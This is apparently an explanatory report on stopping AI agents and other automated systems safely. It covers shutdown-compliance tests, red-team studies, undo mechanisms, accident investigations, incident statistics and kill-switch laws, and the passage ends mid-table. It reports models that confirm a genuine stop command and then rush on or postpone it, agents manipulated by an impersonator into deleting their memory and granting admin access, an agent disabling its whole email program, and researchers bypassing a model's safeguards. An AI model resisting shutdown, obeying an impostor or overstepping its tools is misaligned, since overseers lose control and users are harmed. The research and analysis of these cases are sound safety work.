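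A signature can show a model that a stop command is genuine, as the 24-step pattern does for a strong link, but it does not make the model obey. In the sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models treated the request as a reason to hurry. When told to stop because it had used 95% of its budget for generating text, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

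The scoring counts every postponement as a failure, whether the delay is helpful or harmful. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed the signature but asked for a delay because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". That is disobedience, but a short delay can sometimes do less harm than an instant halt, as with the half-finished oil trade.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an agent did real damage by obeying the wrong person. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had their own email accounts, files and virtual machines. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the user ID did not match and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, complied with a request to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory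 and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access.

In another case, an agent had published people's names without permission, and a researcher used this mistake to make it promise to leave the server. The agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to halt its own processing and replied whenever somebody new addressed it. It also refused requests from users who had nothing to do with the dispute, until its owner told it to stay. In a third incident, an agent had no tool for deleting an email containing a secret, so it disabled its whole email program. It lost a useful function and may have left the secret exposed, because it didn't make sure that the secret was gone.

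Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so these cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. They also show that willingness to shut down is a vulnerability when an agent cannot verify who is asking.

### Language models that break when retrained

A weak link avoids the problem of false commands because it responds to heat, not to a message. The closest equivalent researchers have built in a language model guards against harmful retraining. Anyone with a copy of a model can try to remove its safety training by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples). *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an earlier case in which ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

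Their method, SEAM, prepares a model so that harmful fine-tuning also destroys its general ability. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each of which reduces its error on the training examples. The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. Let gₐ be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for ordinary ones. After one small harmful step of size η, the error on ordinary tasks changes by about:

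**−η × |gₐ| × |g_b| × cos(angle between gₐ and g_b)**

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and the model gets better at ordinary tasks too. SEAM trains the model until the gradients point in opposing directions, which makes the cosine negative. With both gradients of length 1, a step size of 0.01 and a cosine of −0.5, each harmful step raises the ordinary error by 0.005. The formula holds only for small steps, so Wang and colleagues add a second term that raises the model's error on harmful examples in advance. An attacker then needs more steps, and each one damages the model more. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also helps keep it useful.

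Tests of SEAM covered five models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. Mild attacks left the models barely more harmful, while strong ones made them practically unusable. The models could still learn legitimate tasks, such as sorting news stories and solving math problems. This ability corresponds to the "always" half of the weapon requirement.

SEAM resembles a weak link in that the dangerous process itself disables the system. It also relies on the difficulty of separating an AI model's dangerous functions from its useful ones. But an attacker who ruins one copy of a model can try again on another with different settings, whereas a melted capacitor disables the only weapon there is. Wang and colleagues note that most earlier defenses failed against larger training sets or faster learning, so engineers have no equivalent of a melting point that they can measure once and rely on.

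SEAM also doesn't protect against accidents during ordinary work. If an agent misreads a record and closes the wrong valve, its model stays intact because nobody has retrained it. And if somebody did retrain the model behind a running service, the collapsed model might still send garbled commands to the service's tools, so an operator would still have to cut off the agent's access to make it inert.

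### Reversible, compensable and final actions

Once an agent has stopped, the harm that remains depends on whether anyone can undo what it did. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how agents recover from faults, sorts actions into three classes. People can completely undo a reversible action, such as a free reservation. They cannot fully undo a compensable action, but another action can make up for it, usually at a cost. They can neither undo a final action nor make up for it with another.

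Suppose a client moves a meeting from Monday to Thursday, and an agent begins the seven steps needed to rearrange a traveler's trip. An operator stops the agent during the fourth step.

| Step | Action | Class | Condition after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a hotel room for Thursday | Reversible | Done, with free cancellation |
| 2 | Buy a Thursday flight for $480 | Compensable | Done, and the airline will refund all but $60 |
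| 3 | Give up a seat on Monday's flight, which is full | Final | Done, and somebody on the waiting list has the seat |
| 4 | Buy a $40 train ticket with no refunds | Final | Unknown, because no confirmation came back |
| 5 | Cancel Monday's hotel room | Compensable | Not started, and the hotel charges $200 after 6 p.m. |
| 6 | Reserve a taxi | Reversible | Not started |
| 7 | Correct the traveler's calendar | Reversible | Not started, so it still shows Monday |

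If nobody does anything, the hotel charges $200 that evening, and the traveler may go to the airport on the wrong day. Undoing as much as possible costs $60 for the flight, plus $40 if the train payment went through, and leaves the traveler without a flight on either day. If the agent was right about the meeting, finishing the remaining steps is better, because it costs nothing beyond the planned price of the trip. But if the operator stopped the agent because the client had never moved the meeting, the traveler needs to be there on Monday and no longer has a seat.

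As with the water utility's valves and pumping stations, a different order would have made the stop much less harmful. The agent could have first reserved the hotel and taxi, corrected the calendar and bought the Thursday flight, leaving the actions that could not be undone until last. Stopping it after those four steps would have left the Monday trip intact, and returning to that trip would have cost $60. An action's class can also change with time, as with the hotel room at 6 p.m., and some laws delay when an action becomes final.

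### How well agents recover from a half-finished action

Sah and colleagues most often studied the problem of the missing train ticket confirmation, where a request succeeds but the reply gets lost, so the agent doesn't know whether to try again. They caused this by breaking the connection, but an operator who interrupts an agent during a payment can create the same uncertainty.

The researchers ran each workflow with and without the fault, and counted recovery only for workflows the agent could complete without it. Two small open models completed 84% of the runs without the fault, but when the reply went missing, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents whose program simply retried performed the same action twice in 53% of all trials, and sent a wire transfer twice in 35% of the wire-transfer trials. Newer commercial models did no better. With simple retries,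 Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in about 21% of cases.

The timing of the fault made a large difference. Sah and colleagues compared faults at three moments in four multi-stage workflows, using the two commercial models.

| What the program does after a fault | Recovery if the fault comes before the change | Halfway through the change | After the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
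| Tries again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Tries again with a label that identifies repeats | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Checks whether the action took effect, then decides | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Faults halfway through a change were the hardest to recover from. Checking first helped in only one of the four workflows, where the agent could see that a new cloud service was already running and just had to direct traffic to it. In another, the interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked further work, and the agent's program had no way to remove it.

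The label in the second row works only if the receiving service recognizes it and ignores a repeated request. Across all 12 workflows in the main test, three services could do this, and the commercial models recovered in 33% of cases. When Sah and colleagues gave every service this ability, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the banks, shops and software companies that receive an agent's requests, and the agent's developer may have little influence over them.

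### Prototypes that give agents an undo function

Several research teams have adapted the transaction, an idea from databases, which takes effect either completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's entire task as one transaction. The work becomes permanent only if it meets the task's conditions, and otherwise the system reverses or compensates for its effects. *SagaLLM* (2025) instead divides a long task into steps that take effect separately and can each be compensated for. In the travel example, this would mean attaching a refund request to the flight purchase before the agent made it.

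Undoing an agent's actions seems to take little time or code when the designers control everything the agent touches. *Cordon* (2026) keeps an agent's changes in a staging area and discards them if something goes wrong. In 15 scripted trials without a language model, half of the rollbacks took no more than 4.17 milliseconds. *Atomix* (2026) handles reversible and irreversible tool actions differently, and needs about 17 lines of code to connect each tool. These figures are of little use for judging purchases from outside companies, because a staging area cannot take back a payment once it has been sent.

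*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains why undoing gets harder in realistic work. One task may edit files, add records to a database and call a web service, and each keeps earlier versions in its own way or not at all. If several agents share a database, undoing one agent's work must not erase what the others have done since. Restoring the agent itself to a checkpoint is also risky. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, a careless restore can repeat an action that has already taken effect or revive a permission that was supposed to lapse. For example, an operator who revoked an agent's access might accidentally return it by restoring an earlier checkpoint.

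### The outside world after a stop

Tests of whether agents obey a stop order rarely measure the state of the outside world afterwards. Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that models proposed, so the models could neither change anything by ignoring the stop nor leave work half-finished by obeying it. Jia and colleagues simulated all their tools, so their test records whether an agent held back a queued dose of medication but involves no patient who might have needed it. Sah and colleagues check databases, payments and messages after each run, but they study faults, not stop orders.

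The *Always-On Agents* survey found the same gap across the wider field. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers deal with rollback, and none measures how well an agent recovers. Researchers have not agreed on what "recovered" means for an agent that runs continuously. For the water utility in the opening example, it could mean that the agent is working again, that the valves are back where they were, or that the town has water.

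## What happened when running systems were stopped

Accident investigators have to establish the state of the outside world after a stop, which tests of AI agents usually leave out. Detailed records exist for four cases, involving a freight train, a trading program and two fleets of driverless cars. None involved an agent built on a language model, and the train had no AI at all. But in each case something stopped or somebody tried to stop it, and the outcome depended on what was still active.

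### The train at Lac-Mégantic

Late on July 5, 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles uphill from Lac-Mégantic. The train's 72 tank cars carried 7.7 million liters of crude oil. He set the hand brakes on seven vehicles and left one of the five locomotives running so that its compressor would keep supplying air to the locomotives' air brakes.

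After the engineer had gone to a hotel for the night, the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel, which put the fire out, and switched off its electrical breakers, in line with the railway's instructions. They discussed the train with a railway employee and a traffic controller, then left. But shutting down the engine had also stopped the compressor, and air began to leak out of the brakes. An hour after the shutdown, the train started to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed in the center of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15 a.m. The fires and explosions killed 47 people.

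The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* calculates that the train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay on the slope.

| Moment | Force from locomotive air brakes (pounds) | Force from hand brakes (pounds) | Total (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the air leaked | 215,500 | 48,600 | 264,100 |
| When the train began to roll | 97,400 | 48,600 | 146,000 |
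| With no air left | 0 | 48,600 | 48,600 |

The train's automatic brakes should have provided a safe default, but the air pressure fell too slowly to trigger them. Each car's brake comes on when pressure drops fairly quickly in a pipe running the length of the train, and this pipe lost only about one pound per square inch a minute. When investigators drained a test car's pipe almost completely over 75 minutes, its brake never came on. The automatic brake depended on how fast the pressure fell, whereas a weak link melts at a certain temperature whether the fire heats it quickly or slowly.

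A second device on the locomotive applies the brakes if the engineer stops responding. It usually also applies them when it loses power, but on this locomotive it drew power directly from the battery, so switching off the breakers had no effect on it. Investigators tested eight of the railway's locomotives, and five did not brake when the breakers were off, though no rule required them to. Two of the other locomotives on the train could have restarted themselves when the air pressure fell, but the engineer had shut them down by hand, which disabled that feature.

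The firefighters were right to stop the engine, because it was feeding oil to the fire. But someone also needed to secure the train, for example by starting another locomotive or setting more hand brakes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* estimates that 17 to 26 hand brakes would have held the train without the air brakes. The engineer had set seven, and he tested them with the locomotives' air brakes on, so the test could not show that the hand brakes were too weak. In a re-enactment, shutting down four locomotives and setting 18 hand brakes took about 17 minutes, eight minutes longer than with seven.

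The locomotives were still not in a safe state after the derailment. They had broken free from the rest of the train and coasted to a halt on an uphill stretch beyond the center of town. Ninety minutes later, with no air left in their brakes, some of them rolled back toward the center. Railway officials then secured them by tightening the hand brakes.

The railway afterwards stopped using one-person crews and stopped carrying crude oil. Canada rewrote parts of its operating rules, and the United States issued an emergency order on securing trains. The Board also recommended physical defenses against runaways, which would work even if a crew made a mistake. Suitable devices already existed, including wheel chocks that weigh as little as 20 pounds.

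### Knight Capital's attempt to remove faulty code

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost control of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to an incomplete installation. A technician had put new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the last one, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on that function. When orders with that setting arrived, seven servers handled them correctly, and the eighth started the old function.

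That function was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted them and had not retested the rest. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders without limit.

Knight's staff could see unwanted positions building up but could not quickly tell where they came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old function too. The SEC found that this "worsened the problem" but did not say how much of the loss it caused. If orders reached all eight servers equally often, the change would have raised the share of orders that triggered the fault from one in eight to all of them.

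Returning to an earlier version is a common and often correct way to stop a software fault. It failed at Knight because the earlier version was no longer safe with the orders now arriving. An operator who replaces a misbehaving AI agent with last month's version runs a similar risk if the surrounding software has since changed.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then it held about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of other stock, which it did not own and would have to buy back. These positions were still open after the orders stopped, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on them.

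Knight's unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average. The account that collected them had a $2 million limit, which they would have passed in about a second at that rate, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm did have an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group. Its staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

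Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The order also required an independent consultant to review the firm's software development, trading limits and incident-handling procedures.

### Robotaxis that moved too soon or waited too long

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped less than two seconds after the impact. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped when its software detected that a wheel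 was slipping, and might otherwise have gone on for as much as 100 feet. The woman survived with severe injuries.

The car was following a safety procedure meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a car left in a traffic lane is a hazard. But the engineering firm Exponent found that the car had misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and its own position. According to Carrier Management (2024), these errors led it to drive on instead of making an emergency stop. The car left the least harmful state available because it misjudged its surroundings, and a weak link cannot make that mistake.

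Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before it moved again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. On October 24, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that one of the state's reasons was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise halted its robotaxi service and later cut its workforce by 24%.

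Waiting for permission can also cause harm. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a confirmation request and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But from about 5 p.m., a surge in requests delayed the answers, and some cars stood waiting at intersections.

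Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, cars wait very little. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. A safeguard that works for one uncertain car can therefore fail for a fleet. Brewer's warning about nuclear weapons, that a single event can defeat several protections at once, applies here too, because the blackout made many cars need help at the same time.

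In a filing to a state regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the area affected by the power outage between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some of them for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, which covers a city hearing in March 2026, reports at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car, which fits Waymo's percentage. But it also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice the number of cars Waymo had in the area. The Authority probably counted stops as cars, since *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at the hearing cited nearly 1,600 stoppages.

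The Authority reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. As few as three cars may have caused all of these delays, so a 96% success rate is only limited reassurance.

Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots in waves. It resumed service in most areas the next day. It has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a blackout area, so that cars there request help less often. This should shorten the queue, but it leaves more decisions to the cars, whereas Koopman advised leaving them fewer after the Cruise crash. Both changes can be right, because driving through a dark intersection and moving again after hitting someone are different decisions, but a designer has to know in advance which decisions need a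 person.

### Stops that worked

Many AI systems have stopped without making anything worse, and Perez describes several. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist and antisemitic messages. The shutdown prevented new posts, and nobody needed Tay to keep posting.

Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2021, California suspended the driverless-testing permit of another company, Pony.ai. Such test programs are among the easiest systems to stop, since the public does not yet rely on them and the cars can stay in a garage.

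The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 was a harder case because airlines used the aircraft to carry passengers every day. Flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes, and the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the whole type on preliminary evidence. The aircraft were in a safe state on the ground. Airlines had to cancel flights or use other aircraft, which was expensive but much better than a third crash.

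Someone other than the operator can sometimes stop a system. In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents before it knew whose they were.

In these cases, the harm depended on the system running, and people could do without the system for a while. Even then, stopping a system does not necessarily undo its earlier decisions. Australia's government had already stopped raising debts through its automated "robodebt" method when a court set aside one of those debts in 2019. Ending the method prevented new debts, but removing an existing one took a separate decision.

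### Perez's study of 1,213 AI incidents

Individual cases cannot show how often people stop harmful AI systems, so Perez analyzed the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms involving AI. He used 80 incidents to develop his method and coded the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez counts only stops that interrupted a harmful deployment, not withdrawals after the harm was over. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. Perez codes this as no stop, although the mall took its robots off patrol within days.

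Most of the 241 stops came from institutions. Companies and other private organizations halted systems in 76 cases, government bodies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Technical cutoffs inside the systems caused the other 32.

Perez also asked whether anybody could have stopped the other 972 systems, and classed none of them as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 cases, a way to stop the system was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, people lacked either the technology to stop the system or the legal or institutional authority to use existing technology.

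| Type of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share with authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By autonomy** | | | |
| Non-agentic tool | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, so the category includes robots and driverless cars. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. Six cases are too few to support a conclusion about agents that run a water supply or trade securities. The physical category is also broader than its name suggests. Eighteen of its 51 technical gaps involved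 chatbots and other conversational systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

Two language models did the first round of coding, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and neither had access to the other's answers. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, since two coders who both usually answer "no stop" will often match. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

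**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For what had stopped the system, κ was 0.46, which implies that the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. For feasibility, it was 0.32, which implies chance agreement of about 41%. Perez points out that κ can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. This is a good defense of the first figure but a weaker one of the second, because the feasibility answers were spread more evenly.

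Perez resolved the disagreements with a fixed procedure and decided the contested agentic and physical cases himself. He also rechecked 24 of the more difficult cases on which the two models had agreed and changed five, so the models can make the same mistake. He has no figure for how well the models agreed on whether authority or technology was missing.

That division also depends on his rule of counting deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content as cases of missing authority, even though he accepts that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance. A reader who gives that limitation more weight would count many cases as missing technology instead. The rule mainly affects informational, economic and societal harms, so it has less effect on the finding that the technology was usually missing in cases of physical harm.

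The 80% may overstate the share of all AI failures that go unstopped, because a failure that somebody stops in time may never reach the database. Suppose 1,000 systems malfunction and operators quietly stop 900 before they do any harm. If the other 100 enter the database, and somebody stopped 20 of them, the database shows a 20% success rate, although the true rate is 92%. Perez acknowledges this bias but notes that the database includes some near harms. The selection is even stronger for Lac-Mégantic and Knight Capital, which were investigated in detail because they were disasters.

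Agentic systems were stopped more often (32%) than non-agentic tools (18%). Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Resistance therefore seems to have been rare in reported incidents, but half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when AI agents were much less capable.

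Perez recorded what stopped each system and what could have stopped it, but not whether the 241 stops left a safe state behind. An orderly shutdown would therefore count the same as one that left problems for others to fix.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a kind of natural experiment in switching off widely available AI. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government imposed restrictions after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities.

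The stop was abrupt. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. On June 12, the script received a normal reply just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time and, at 6:59, an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model that was still available.

Anthropic had stopped the model from answering new requests, but customers' programs kept running. A program designed to switch models could have continued with Opus 4.8. One without a fallback would have received errors until somebody changed it, and any agent it was running could have stopped mid-task.

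Access returned in stages over the next three weeks. On June 26, the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, but customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Subscribers on several plans could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

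Anthropic restored the service with a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 handles it instead. This is graceful degradation, because the user gets a less capable model rather than no answer. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal after the 19-day suspension.

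Anthropic did not estimate how much the disruption harmed its users, so the experiment has no measured outcome. Most of them probably coped fairly easily, because the public had had Fable 5 for only three days, which gave firms little time to build essential services around it or get rid of what they had used before. They also had a substitute from Anthropic. Mythos 5's users may have lost more, since by Anthropic's account no other model was as good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

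The withdrawal is therefore good evidence that a company can switch off a new model worldwide at short notice and bring it back later, but weak evidence about switching off a model that a hospital has used for two years, after its staff have forgotten the old procedures and the previous model is no longer available.

### Outages and dependence

A system can have many users who do not depend on it much. Waymo provides tens of thousands of paid rides a day in California, but when it suspended service during the blackout, most of the harm officials described came from stationary cars. The loss of rides seems to have mattered much less, at least for one night.

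Robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service also stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, because of what police called a "system failure". Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 were affected. Some passengers were stuck for hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). The police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

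A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane is dangerous even if nobody needs the ride, and the remedy is to give it a safe place to stop. When an agent that runs a hospital's medication orders stops, patients still need the orders, so the remedy, as with the grid agent, is a replacement that can take over in time. We could not tell which hospitals have such a replacement by counting how many use AI.

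AI services can also depend on people. The San Francisco blackout disrupted cellular networks as well as traffic lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. More remote staff would shorten the queue for help, but they could not help a car that had lost its connection. At the March 2026 hearing, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it had for each car or how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

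## Laws and designs for a safe halt

Engineers and lawmakers can decide in advance what state an AI agent should stop in, who may order the stop, and who then keeps the service running. Few laws require this. Machinery standards and engineering proposals provide more of the necessary detail than laws do.

### The EU's undefined safe state

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must let its overseers interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". The legislators did not define a safe state, and Perez found no other AI law that does. The omission is partly understandable, because the Act covers systems as different as exam graders and power-grid controllers, and one definition is unlikely to suit both. Technical standards could define a safe state for each kind of equipment, but the EU's standards committee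 is still working on them.

The button is not mandatory yet. The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for stand-alone systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in critical infrastructure. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

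Once the rules apply, a company using a high-risk system will have to suspend it if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, and inform the supplier or distributor and a national regulator. The regulator can order the supplier to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules within 15 working days at most, but cannot order anyone to press the stop button. As Perez observes, the Act sets the sequence in which companies tell one another about a danger but not the sequence in which they act, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

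### Seven binding requirements in forty texts

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven: the EU AI Act, one Californian law, one Vietnamese law, and two sets of rules each in China and South Korea. In most of the seven, the requirement applies to a service or its use. The Californian law, for example, requires an AI company to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labeling of AI-generated content.

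Only the EU, Vietnam and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has "good cause" to refuse. A utility might argue that keeping the water on is good cause. In Vietnam, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require them to do so. None of the forty texts specifies the order of steps for stopping a system, or who may authorize a restart.

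The count partly reflects what Perez chose to include. He left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes. Regulators who license robotaxis can take them off the road without any AI law. A water regulator may similarly have powers over a utility whether or not the utility uses AI.

### Proposals that weigh the harm of stopping

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, better known as SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly and fully, and to take into account that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would not have required anyone to provide a substitute to a hospital that depended on the model. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

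Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a very large AI system to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off users and shut it down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider graded measures, including moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would not have to adopt these measures, so the final rules might not mention backups. An earlier version can also be unsafe, as Knight Capital discovered when it removed its new trading code.

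The bill would also let the Secretary order the company to act after a serious incident, such as one in which an AI system kills at least ten people or interferes with its own shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. These are sensible provisions for stopping a model, but the bill sets no minimum notice for users, so a water utility might learn of the stop only after its agent had stopped responding.

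Montana came closest to requiring a fallback. The original text of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a plan for running the facility without it. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the act. The current law, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that the operator write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies this requirement.

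In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad published guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes such as water treatment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to build in failsafes so that a fault in the AI does not disrupt critical operations. This advice is better than what Montana's law contains, but following it is voluntary.

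| Text | Status in December 2026 | Stop required | Protection for people who depend on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | A way for overseers to interrupt the system | An undefined "safe state" |
| Korean emergency shutdown law | In force | Shutdown at a government agency's request | The company may refuse for "good cause" |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Full shutdown of the model | The developer considers disruption |
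| AI Kill Switch Act | Not passed | Shutdown, or loss of access for some or all users | Officials consider backups and disruption |
| Montana's original bill | Amended before passage | Return to human control | A tested plan to operate without AI |
| Montana's current law | In force | None | A risk management policy |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | None | Failsafes and human responsibility for safety |

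### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders have long used more precise terms for stops. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, divides them into three categories. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the moving parts. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest in a controlled way, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but leaves the power on.

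The designer chooses a category based on what the machine would do without power. Category 0 suits a small saw, which can safely lose power at once. A robot arm swinging a heavy load may need power to brake, so category 1 is safer. Category 2 suits a machine that must hold its position while a worker loads it. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power can start moving again.

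Revoking an agent's credentials in the middle of a task resembles a category 0 stop. Letting the trading agent finish protecting the firm's position and then revoking its credentials resembles category 1, while pausing it with its access intact resembles category 2. The last two rely on the agent's own software to work properly during the stop, which is risky if that software has malfunctioned. Machine builders often add a timer that cuts the power if a controlled stop takes too long. An operator could use a similar timer to revoke an agent's credentials.

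### Graded halts for agents

An agent does many things at once, so an operator may want to stop some of them and keep the rest. Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers build a series of controls to slow an agent down, pause it, isolate it, and finally terminate it. These controls should work outside the agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot tamper with them. The organization using the agent decides how serious a problem must be to justify each step.

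*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a framework for governing AI agents, proposes a similar ladder. It adds a restricted mode, in effect a step between pausing and isolating, in which an agent can still read and summarize information but loses its permission to change anything. In a hospital, for example, the agent could go on summarizing the charts that a doctor is authorized to see.

| Halt | What the agent can still do | Main drawback |
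|---|---|---|
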